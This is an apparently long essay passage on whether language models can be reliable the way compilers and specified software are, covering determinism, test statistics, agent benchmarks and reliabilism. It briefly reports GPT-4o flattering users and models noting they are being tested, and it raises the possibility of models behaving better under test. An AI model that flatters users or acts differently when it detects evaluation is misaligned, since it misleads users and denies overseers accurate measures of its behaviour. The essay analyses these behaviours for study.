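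The checking program confirms that the C code contains every block and connection in the diagram and no others. It also confirms that each block runs after the blocks that supply its inputs. If an adder feeds a multiplier, the adder has to run first, but two unconnected blocks can run in either order. A diagram can therefore have many correct translations, and the checker accepts any of them.

Berard and Kreckel have also made CompCert's trusted base smaller. Framatome's C code copies many small blocks of data, and unverified code in the compiler used to generate the instructions for each copy. They moved most of this work into the proved part of the compiler, and the functions that copy input signals became 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome must still complete some practical and administrative steps before adopting the change. Even then, Berard and Kreckel write, it will have to test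 the whole safety system, because a compiler that correctly translates a faulty diagram still produces a faulty program.

### Prompts as source code

*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay by an engineer at the software security company Trail of Bits, rejects the comparison between language models and compilers. A compiler preserves the meaning of the source code and is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. The essay says that a language model guarantees neither property, and that determinism is the most important difference.

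The main example from Trail of Bits is a C function that takes a whole number n and returns n + 1. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, three leading models at the time, translated it into a Python function that also returns n + 1. According to Trail of Bits, the translation changed the function's meaning. On most computers, the largest number this C type can hold is 2,147,483,647, and C doesn't define the result of adding 1 to it. Python's whole numbers have no upper limit, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648.

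But this translation is correct by the criterion for compilers. It gives the right result wherever the C standard defines one, and any result is acceptable where it doesn't. CompCert's stricter definition of C makes the result −2,147,483,648, so all three models were wrong by that definition. We can reach a verdict in both cases because the prompt contained C code and C has a definition. The example also doesn't involve randomness, since the three models gave the same answer.

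Trail of Bits adds that the original programmer may have relied on how one compiler handled the overflow. If so, nothing in the C code shows it, and a different C compiler could break the program too.

The essay's other example is closer to everyday use. A developer ran Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that looks for copied code, and it stopped with an error. Asked for help, Claude blamed a function that calls itself and rewrote it. The error disappeared, but Vendetect now reported nothing at all, and its tests failed. The actual cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which macOS normally treats as the same name. The developer presumably thought it too obvious to mention that Vendetect should still detect copied code, and a model that made the same change every time would have broken that requirement too.

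In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar defends calling language models compilers because they let programmers work at a higher level, as C once freed them from writing machine instructions. Haldar argues that this doesn't require determinism, since engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computers already contain many unpredictable parts, such as caches, which keep copies of some data in fast memory. Haldar recommends writing detailed specifications, testing the code that the model produces, and feeding the results back to the model.

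Haldar is right that unpredictable parts can make a predictable whole, but the designers have to know what must stay the same. In the case of the cache, it is hard to predict whether a given item will be there. This affects how long the computer takes to read the item but not which value it gets, because engineers designed the cache so that the value would always be right. Haldar's advice also begins with a specification, so it works only as far as somebody has written down what the program should do.

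Vando, in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, agrees with Trail of Bits that models aren't compilers but disagrees about why. Vando imagines a compiler that randomly chooses which of the processor's storage slots holds each value. Its machine code would differ every time, but the program would behave the same, so the compiler would be just as useful. Vando then made a language model repeatable, setting the temperature to zero in one test and fixing the random seed in another. In each test, the model wrote the same one-sentence story about a broken robot on every run. Programmers would still have to review such a model's code.

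According to Vando, the difference is that programming languages have semantics, a definition of what each program does, and prompts don't. The definition of Java is 892 pages long. If a Java program doesn't behave as defined, the Java tools have a bug that somebody can fix. People could define prompts this way too, but Vando thinks prompts would then start to look like a programming language and lose much of their appeal.

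In *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, Eline (2026) focuses more on what happens after a mistake. All the major compilers have bugs, and very few people use a verified one. But when someone reports a bug, developers can find the faulty code, repair it and add a test that will catch the bug if it returns. Nobody can find the weights that caused a language model's mistake, and even someone who found them could not adjust them.

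Yang and colleagues' results support what Eline says about compilers, but the contrast with models is a little too sharp, because developers can train a model further on examples of a mistake and then rerun the prompts that exposed it. However, that training changes weights that the model also uses for other answers, so fixing one mistake can cause another. Eline's account also depends on Vando's point, because someone reporting a bug has to say what the correct result would have been.

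### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Vando warns that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee repeatable answers, even though the software always takes the most probable token at that setting.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

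The variation starts with rounding. A computer rounds the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a different order can slightly change the probabilities. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one is more likely.

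The order changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. The software adds numbers in whatever order is fastest for a batch of that size, and the size depends on how many other people are using the server. *LLM-42*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, gives this explanation too. A common explanation is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable sequence, but He showed that this isn't the main cause. When he repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last digit. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be deterministic for any given batch while a user's answer still depends on which batch the request is in.

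He then replaced the operations responsible with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacements make the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best repeatable version. Other developers have adopted the method, including LMSYS, whose *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building it into SGLang, a popular program for running language models.

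Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect one token at a time. They ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared its first choice of token at 32,640 positions. The choice differed at 62 of them, or 0.19 per cent. When they repeated the run without a batch, every choice was the same.

Even a rate this low affects many answers, since one changed token can send the rest of the text in a different direction. If each token had an independent 0.19 per cent chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in a 300-token answer would be:

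*1 − 0.9981³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.43*

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to train away this kind of variation by penalising a model whenever its two leading tokens were nearly tied. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share of answers that differed between the two ways of running the model fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent. But the share of problems the model solved also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The penalty widened the lead of whichever token the model already preferred, right or wrong.

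So a model can become more repeatable and less accurate at the same time. Different answers can also both be right. Queens is part of New York City, so the eight answers that differed from the rest did not contradict them.

### A random method with a guaranteed error rate

Encryption software often needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long. It commonly finds them by picking large numbers at random and checking each one with the Miller–Rabin test, which also makes random choices. The test has an exact specification, which is to report whether a given number is prime.

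For an odd number n greater than 1, one round of the test goes like this:

1. Write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd.
2. Choose a random whole number a from 1 to n − 1, and find the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n.
3. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, then n passes the round.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder and divide by n again, up to s − 1 times. If the new remainder is ever n − 1, then n passes. If not, n is composite, meaning that it is not prime.

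Take n = 25, for which n − 1 is 2³ × 3. If a is 2, the first remainder is 8. Squaring 8 gives 64, which leaves 14, and squaring 14 gives 196, which leaves 21. None of these remainders is 24, so the test correctly reports that 25 is composite. If a is 7, the first remainder is 18. Squaring it gives 324, which leaves 24, so 25 passes the round although it is not prime. This happens for four of the 24 possible values of a (1, 7, 18 and 24), so a single round is wrong about 25 one time in six.

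A prime number passes whatever a is. The verdict "composite" is therefore always true, as Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, emphasises, and only the verdict "prime" can be wrong. Mathematicians have proved that no odd composite number passes for more than a quarter of the possible choices. If the software runs k rounds with independent random choices, the probability that it calls a given composite number prime is at most:

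*4⁻ᵏ*

For 20 rounds this is about 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

This limit holds for every composite number, regardless of which numbers people usually test. It holds even for a number an attacker has picked to cause trouble, as long as the attacker can't predict the random choices. The share of "prime" verdicts that are wrong also depends on how many composite numbers people test, so it may not be one in a trillion. If someone tested only composite numbers, every "prime" verdict would be wrong, however rare such verdicts were.

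Removing the randomness would make the test worse. A version that always used a = 7 would be repeatable, but it would report 25 as prime every time. Removing the randomness from a language model can also make it give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose again that a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.4. If the software draws at random from these probabilities, the answer is right 40 per cent of the time, but at temperature zero it is always "Sydney". With a fixed seed, the software repeats whichever answer that seed produces.

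Repeatability is still useful. Developers can reproduce a failure and see whether a change has fixed it, and scientists can rerun an analysis and get the same text. Repeatability also made Csmith possible, since a difference between two compilers would prove little if each compiler's results varied from run to run. But repeatability can't show that an answer is correct, so an AI agent's high consistency score doesn't show that the agent is right.

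### What English leaves open

Suppose a user asks a model for "a program that splits a restaurant bill equally", and three people use it to split a £100 bill. £100 can't be divided into three equal amounts of whole pence. One program might charge everyone £33.34 and collect two pence too much. Another might charge one person £33.34 and the other two £33.33, which adds up to £100 but isn't quite equal. A third might charge everyone £33.33 and leave the restaurant a penny short. A program that charged each person £50 would clearly be wrong, but the prompt doesn't specify which of the other three to write.

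A programmer who writes the program in C has to put one of these rules, or another, in the source code. Every correct C compiler will preserve that rule, even if the programmer chose it without thinking. With the English prompt, the model chooses the rule, and the user may not find out until somebody complains about the penny. This would be true even of a model that never made a factual mistake and always gave the same answer.

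Framatome's engineers also leave some choices to their software, such as the order in which unconnected blocks run. This is safe because they have established that the order does not affect what the diagram means. A C compiler can likewise choose storage slots and the order of evaluation, within limits set by the definition of C. English has no such definition, so it does not determine which differences between two programs matter.

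Some prompts do settle which outputs are correct, such as one that contains Turner's condition for the greatest common divisor. If a user gives a model a C program and asks for equivalent machine code, the model acts as an unverified compiler, and we can judge its output by the same standard as CompCert's. The restaurant bill prompt gives no standard for assigning the odd penny until somebody decides who should pay it.

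## What can a track record show when there is no specification?

A user can judge answers one at a time and count the good ones without first writing a general definition of a good answer. Suppose the biologist asks a model for 200 protein summaries over a year, checks each against the literature, and finds 190 fit to use. What can the biologist infer from that count about the next summary?

### A success rate belongs to a mix of tasks

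In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. For a system that handles separate requests, we can define *statistical reliability* as the chance of success on a request drawn at random from the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs the system receives in use.

A conventional program doesn't wear out, but its failures can still look random. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA, grant that software by itself is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". But the outside world supplies inputs in an unpredictable order, and only some of them trigger a fault, so failures arrive irregularly.

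A model's success rate depends on the mix of requests it receives. Suppose it succeeds on 99 per cent of short requests and 80 per cent of long ones. It will succeed about 97 per cent of the time for a user who sends 90 per cent short requests, but about 82 per cent of the time for one who sends 90 per cent long requests. The reliability of conventional software also depends on how it is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Testers who want to know what a particular user will experience therefore need what Littlewood and Wright call operational testing, which uses test cases with the same statistical properties as real use.

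### What 3,000 clean trials support

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and each trial is an independent draw from the operational profile. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be before such a clean run becomes surprising, we can set this chance to 5 per cent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

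*p ≈ 3/n*

By the rule of three, after 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. After 30 such trials, we can be equally confident only that it is below about 10 per cent.

"95 per cent confident" means that if the failure rate were at or above the bound, a run this clean would happen at most one time in 20. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) puts it more simply, as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the requirement. Strictly, that reading also needs an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the test. If all rates were equally likely, the two readings give almost the same number.

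For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A failure during the test also increases the number of trials needed. With one failure in n trials, the 95 per cent bound is about 4.7/n, so supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 4,700 trials. The biologist saw ten failures in 200, which is 5 per cent, but the long-run rate could easily be as high as 8 per cent.

### Failures too rare to test for

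The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of trials, so showing that failures are very rare can take too many trials to be practical. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives two examples. The software in the main protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, and engineers can plausibly simulate the 3,000 demands needed to support that. For aircraft flight control, the limit may be one failure in a billion hours. Supporting that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, the test would take more than 300 years.

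The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure within 30 years.

Butler and Finelli calculated that if software has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, ten copies would have to run for about 114,000 years on average before one failed. They conclude that nobody can establish such a low failure rate by treating software as a black box, which means looking only at its inputs and outputs.

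Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should expect who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If the observer sees a program run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it survives a further time t is:

*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. An observer who needs an even chance that the program will last a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000, must have had almost that much confidence before the test began.

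Repairing faults as they appear brings smaller and smaller gains, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

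Butler and Finelli show that testing would take just as long if three separately written programs voted, because testers could confirm the gain in reliability only by looking for joint failures, which would be very rare. If each program fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson's experiment also gives reason to doubt that the programs would fail independently.

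The same problem affects AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, report that agents built on the same model often fail together. Suppose each of three agents is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A majority of them would be wrong in about 3 per cent of cases if their errors were independent, but in 10 per cent if they always made the same errors.

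Most people who use a language model don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as 10⁻⁹. If the biologist can accept one bad summary in a hundred, 300 trials without a bad summary are enough. At this level, a track record can be good evidence even when nobody understands how the system works, if the trials are a fair sample and someone judges them correctly.

### What knowledge of the design adds

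Makers of specified tools rarely have to rely on black-box testing alone. An adding circuit, for example, uses the same small component for every binary digit. The component takes two digits and a carry, so it has eight possible inputs. An engineer can test all eight, check how the components are connected, and work out what the circuit will do with numbers nobody has tried.

Zimmermann tested the single-precision functions exhaustively, and *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) says the same can be done for a few control programs. The results of exhaustive tests don't depend on which inputs are common.

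When there are too many inputs to test them all, we can use the rule of three to estimate how much a proof adds. Lee and colleagues found no rounding errors on a billion random inputs. If those inputs were an even sample of all double-precision numbers, the share of wrong results is probably below three in a billion. That would still allow about 55 billion wrong results, all of which a proof of correct rounding would rule out.

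Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about proofs because a proof applies to a formal description of a product, not to the product itself. In 1993, they thought proof might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it did not yet do so for any. CompCert has since come much closer to that level of assurance, although two of its bugs came from a mismatch between a processor and its formal description.

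They were also sceptical about trusting a product because its makers had succeeded before. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and we started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is:

*(n + 1) / (n + 2)*

After ten successes, the probability of another is 11/12, which leaves one chance in 12 of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the next product is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. The assumption seems at least as doubtful for a new language model, whose developers may have trained it on different data and in a different way from the last one.

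Ladkin and Littlewood think that assessors of critical software usually need both an operating history and knowledge of the design. For language models, assessors have much more operating history than knowledge of the design. A model's developers can inspect its weights, but nobody can yet use them to work out that success on some requests guarantees success on others, as is possible with the adding circuit.

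### When past results carry over

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists conditions that engineers must establish before using this kind of mathematics. For a language model, the main ones are that someone can tell successes from failures, that future tasks resemble the tested ones, that the system doesn't change, and that it behaves in tests as it does in use.

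Ladkin requires perfect detection of failures, so the test oracle problem arises here too. If a checker notices only half of the failures, 3,000 trials with none recorded support a bound of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1. If there is a kind of failure that the checker never notices, the trials put no limit on how often it occurs. For instance, a biologist who doesn't know about an important experiment will approve every summary that leaves it out.

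Even published tests can have wrong answer keys. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a model plays a customer service agent who changes bookings and issues refunds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the models' accuracy rose considerably. The models also appeared better at judging their own answers, because a model that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

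The mix of inputs has to match as well. Ladkin gives the example of critical software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a certain combination of inputs. In this mode, the software displays internal data and routinely fails at its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old application but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail despite its perfect record. Ladkin therefore wants the old and new mixes to be identical, not just similar.

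Nobody can meet this standard for a general-purpose language model, because users can ask it anything. A model's ability also varies greatly between kinds of task. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that models could manage tasks of similar length in software and mathematics, but that the tasks they could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to use a computer by looking at its screen. For modest claims, though, a rough match may be enough. A chemist who asks a model the same sort of question every week can reasonably expect about the same success rate as last month.

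That expectation fails if the developer has since replaced the model. Pan and colleagues argue that test results apply to one exact configuration, and that after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, the affected parts need to be tested again. Before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, a user might have collected 3,000 answers without any flattery, but could not have used them to predict the model's answers after the update.

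Ladkin adds that software must start each run from a known state. A new conversation with a language model can meet this condition, but an agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks may not. If it writes down a wrong fact on Monday, every task that uses the note on Tuesday may fail for the same reason, so Tuesday's results are not independent trials.

Finally, testers can fail to notice a difference between the test and actual use. Ladkin describes software whose developer had assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Tests with good reception would not have revealed this dependence, no matter how many were run.

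Being tested can itself change how a language model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that the output of newer models more often included statements that they were being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will not correct the estimate of its reliability. Conventional software can have this fault too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, but investigators could find the instructions responsible in the cars' code.

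### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability can't yet apply directly to AI agents, because people have not agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will face, or under what conditions. So they looked at what engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries require of their systems, and measured four properties.

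| Property | Question | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | They ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong? | They asked it for its confidence, from 0 to 100, after each task |
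| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious are the results? | A language model read the records and looked for violations |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted the 26 sound tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so that most of the remaining variation came from causes such as batch size.

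If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is:

*(2p − 1)²*

An agent that always succeeds scores 1. An agent that succeeds with probability p = 0.9 scores 0.8² = 0.64, and one with p = 0.5 scores 0. The formula measures only how much the outcome varies, so an agent that succeeds one time in ten also scores 0.64, and one that always fails scores 1.

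Rabanser and colleagues explain why this matters by comparing two agents that both succeed 60 per cent of the time. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, so its average consistency is 1 and a user can learn which tasks to give it. The other has a 60 per cent chance of solving any task each time it tries, so its consistency is 0.04 and a user can't tell in advance whether it will succeed.

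Five runs are too few to measure an agent's consistency precisely. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run will sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row by luck, which counts as perfect consistency. Its average consistency score over many tasks would be 0.2, although its true consistency is 0.

Rabanser and colleagues measured predictability by calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it says it is 80 per cent confident. It discriminates well if it is more confident about its right answers than its wrong ones. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time and claims 70 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

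Over the 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score improved only a little. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's tasks are more open-ended. Even the newest models often solved a task on one run and failed it on another, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded.

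Progress was clearer on other measures. Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. Recent models also broke far fewer rules. Their most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The overall score is a poor summary of these results. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weight. It leaves out safety, which improved markedly, because an average would hide rare disasters. Consistency includes whether an agent takes the same steps at the same cost each time, which may not matter to someone who only wants a right answer. Whether the agent gets the same outcome each time counts for only a ninth of the total. Most models already scored near the maximum for coping with faults and changed formats, so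 those scores had little room to rise.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs its own measures because current agents are far from always right. They accept the objection that accuracy will eventually make these measures unnecessary, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks and ran the agents in only one way on each. Their results may not hold for the stronger models released since the study.

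The number of tasks limits what such tests can show. A model that passed all 26 τ-bench tasks could still fail up to 11 per cent of similar tasks, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Running each task five times isn't equivalent to testing the model on 130 tasks, because repeated runs only show how it does on the same 26.

### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, is also based on success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the model's probability of success to the time people needed, and finds where the curve crosses 50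 per cent.

When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the leading models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

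This is very fast progress. But a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails at half the tasks of that length. The horizon doesn't show whether the model always fails at the same tasks, or how short a task must be before it hardly ever fails.

METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, which are much shorter. In February 2026, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 1 hour and 3 minutes, a ratio of about 13.8. On a logistic curve, going from 50 to 99 per cent takes about 3.3 times as many such reductions in length as going from 50 to 80 per cent. If the curve held that far, the 99 per cent horizon would be:

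*14.5 hours ÷ 13.8^3.3 ≈ 9 seconds*

METR makes no such claim, and the true figure could be very different. A few faulty tasks or grading errors could determine the result near 99 per cent. The calculation shows only how far apart "succeeds half the time" and "almost always succeeds" can be.

Even the 50 per cent figures are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a slightly later estimate of about 12 hours for the same model, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tests contained few tasks that long, and for many of those it had to guess how long people would take. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation. The horizons themselves were less robust. Taking account of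 people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

METR's November update also included work with no answer key. In one test, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People can therefore keep a track record even for open-ended work, but an expert has to judge each result, so running many trials takes a lot of expert time.

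### How errors add up over many steps

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right with a probability of 0.99, and a single error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is:

*0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82*

If each step succeeds or fails independently, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 0.37 chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To succeed 99 per cent of the time over 20 steps, it would have to get each step right about 99.95 per cent of the time.

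Butler and Finelli use the same formula for flight software. A program that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. If it failed on one input in a million, it would have about a 30 per cent chance of failing during the flight.

Real tasks don't follow this formula exactly. If Claude Opus 4.6 had made errors at a constant rate and never recovered from them, a 50 per cent horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 4.7 hours, but METR estimated about one hour. This suggests that some short tasks are much harder for the model than their length implies, and some long ones much easier. With a constant error rate, the 99 per cent horizon would be about 13 minutes instead of nine seconds. Both calculations have the same 50 per cent horizon, so only a large number of tests on short tasks could show which is more accurate.

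Agents can also correct their own mistakes. If an agent found and repaired half of its errors in the 20-step task, its chance of success would rise from 0.82 to about 0.90. How often it can do this depends on the task. A programming error may make a test fail at the next step, but an agent that misreads a paper early in a literature review may find nothing that reveals the mistake.

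## Does "reliable" mean the same thing in both cases?

People call a sine routine or a language model reliable if its success rate is high, but measuring that rate requires deciding which outputs were successes. The sine routine's outputs can be checked against its specification, while a reader has to judge whether a language model's protein summary is a success.

### What engineers mean by the word

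In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out to record the vocabulary that engineers of dependable systems share. They define reliability as "continuity of correct service". A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and the service is correct when it does what the system is intended to do.

A specification describes that function, but it may describe it badly. So for Avižienis and colleagues, a system fails if it departs from its specification or if it follows one that misdescribes its function. The sorting routine that threw away a duplicate failed in the first way. The routine that returned the house numbers as 10, 2, 9 failed in the second, because it followed its specification but its user wanted a different order.

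Faults in a specification include omissions, contradictions and unwarranted assumptions, and people may notice them only after they cause trouble. Avižienis and colleagues therefore accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgement to identify.

The engineering definition therefore requires a function, but not strictly a written specification. When a biologist asks a language model for a protein summary, we could say the function is whatever the biologist intends. A summary that leaves out the one result the biologist needed would then be a failure, even though that result wasn't in any written specification.

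This makes the definition usable, but less precise than it is for a calculator. If the biologist realises only after reading the summary that they care about the protein's role in disease, it is unclear whether the summary failed or the biologist's intention changed. The same summary might serve a biochemist well and a doctor badly. A calculator's maker avoids such disputes by stating one function for all buyers.

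### A high share of true beliefs

Philosophers have a definition of reliability that doesn't mention functions. It comes from process reliabilism, a theory Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains. On this theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Sight, memory and careful reasoning qualify, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it can be less than 100 per cent and must be well above 50.

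The simplest case for saying that "reliable" has one meaning rests on defining a process's reliability as the share of the resulting beliefs that are true. This definition doesn't depend on how the process works, so it applies equally to reading a thermometer, using a calculator, asking a colleague and asking a language model.

The theory also allows for bad inputs. Reasoning can't be expected to produce true conclusions from false premises, so Goldman requires only that it usually produce true conclusions from true ones. Similarly, it doesn't count against a calculator's reliability if a student types in a wrong measurement, or against a language model's if it accurately summarises a fraudulent paper.

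A belief, such as "this protein binds to that one", can be true or false, but a choice of which findings to include in a summary can't. We could turn the choice into a claim, such as "these are the findings that matter most", but people would dispute it for the same reasons they dispute whether the summary is good.

A well-known objection concerns people who don't know that their process is reliable. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he or anyone else could have it. Norman comes to believe, through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, yet most people feel that Norman isn't justified in holding it. Goldman later suggested that people judge such cases by a mental list of processes they have found to be reliable, and that clairvoyance isn't on the list.

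A chemist could be in Norman's position. Suppose a model is right about melting points 99 per cent of the time, and the chemist believes its answers without ever having checked one or heard how well it performs. The process is reliable, but the chemist has no reason to think so. To convince other people, a scientist needs such a reason as well as a reliable process.

### Which process, over which tasks?

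To calculate a share of true beliefs, we have to decide which beliefs to count. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, insist that a complete theory must identify the process it refers to, which is hard. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes that they are looking at a computer. The process that produced the belief can be described as vision, as vision in good conditions, or as vision in good conditions at that exact place and time. Each description covers a different set of beliefs, and the share of true beliefs may differ from set to set.

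Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions about proteins and got 920 right. Of the 100 questions about rarely studied proteins, it got 60 right. Ten of those 100 questions were about plant proteins, and it got nine right. A biologist now asks about a rarely studied plant protein. We could call the process that produces the answer 92, 60 or 90 per cent reliable, depending on how narrowly we describe the questions it answers. If we narrow the description until it covers only this question, the figure will be 100 per cent if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong, and "reliable" will mean no more than "true".

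The problem is worse for a model that people use for many kinds of task. "Asking the model" covers translation, arithmetic, medical advice and reading a computer screen, and METR found very large differences in what models could do in different areas. It is also not obvious which tasks belong together. Two questions that look alike to a biologist may differ in a way that greatly affects the model's answers, such as how often they came up in the training documents.

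If a tool is right on every input, its reliability doesn't depend on which inputs we count. LLVM's single-precision sine is correctly rounded for every input when the processor rounds to nearest, so it is 100 per cent right for small and large angles alike. But a specification alone doesn't give a tool this advantage. GNU libc's J₀ has a specification too, and its accuracy depends on whether we count the inputs near the points where the function crosses zero.

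Engineers deal with this by specifying an operational profile and quoting a failure rate for it. That gives a definite rate, but the biologist still doesn't know which profile the next question belongs to, and philosophers haven't agreed on a general answer either.

### Instruments, experts and neural networks

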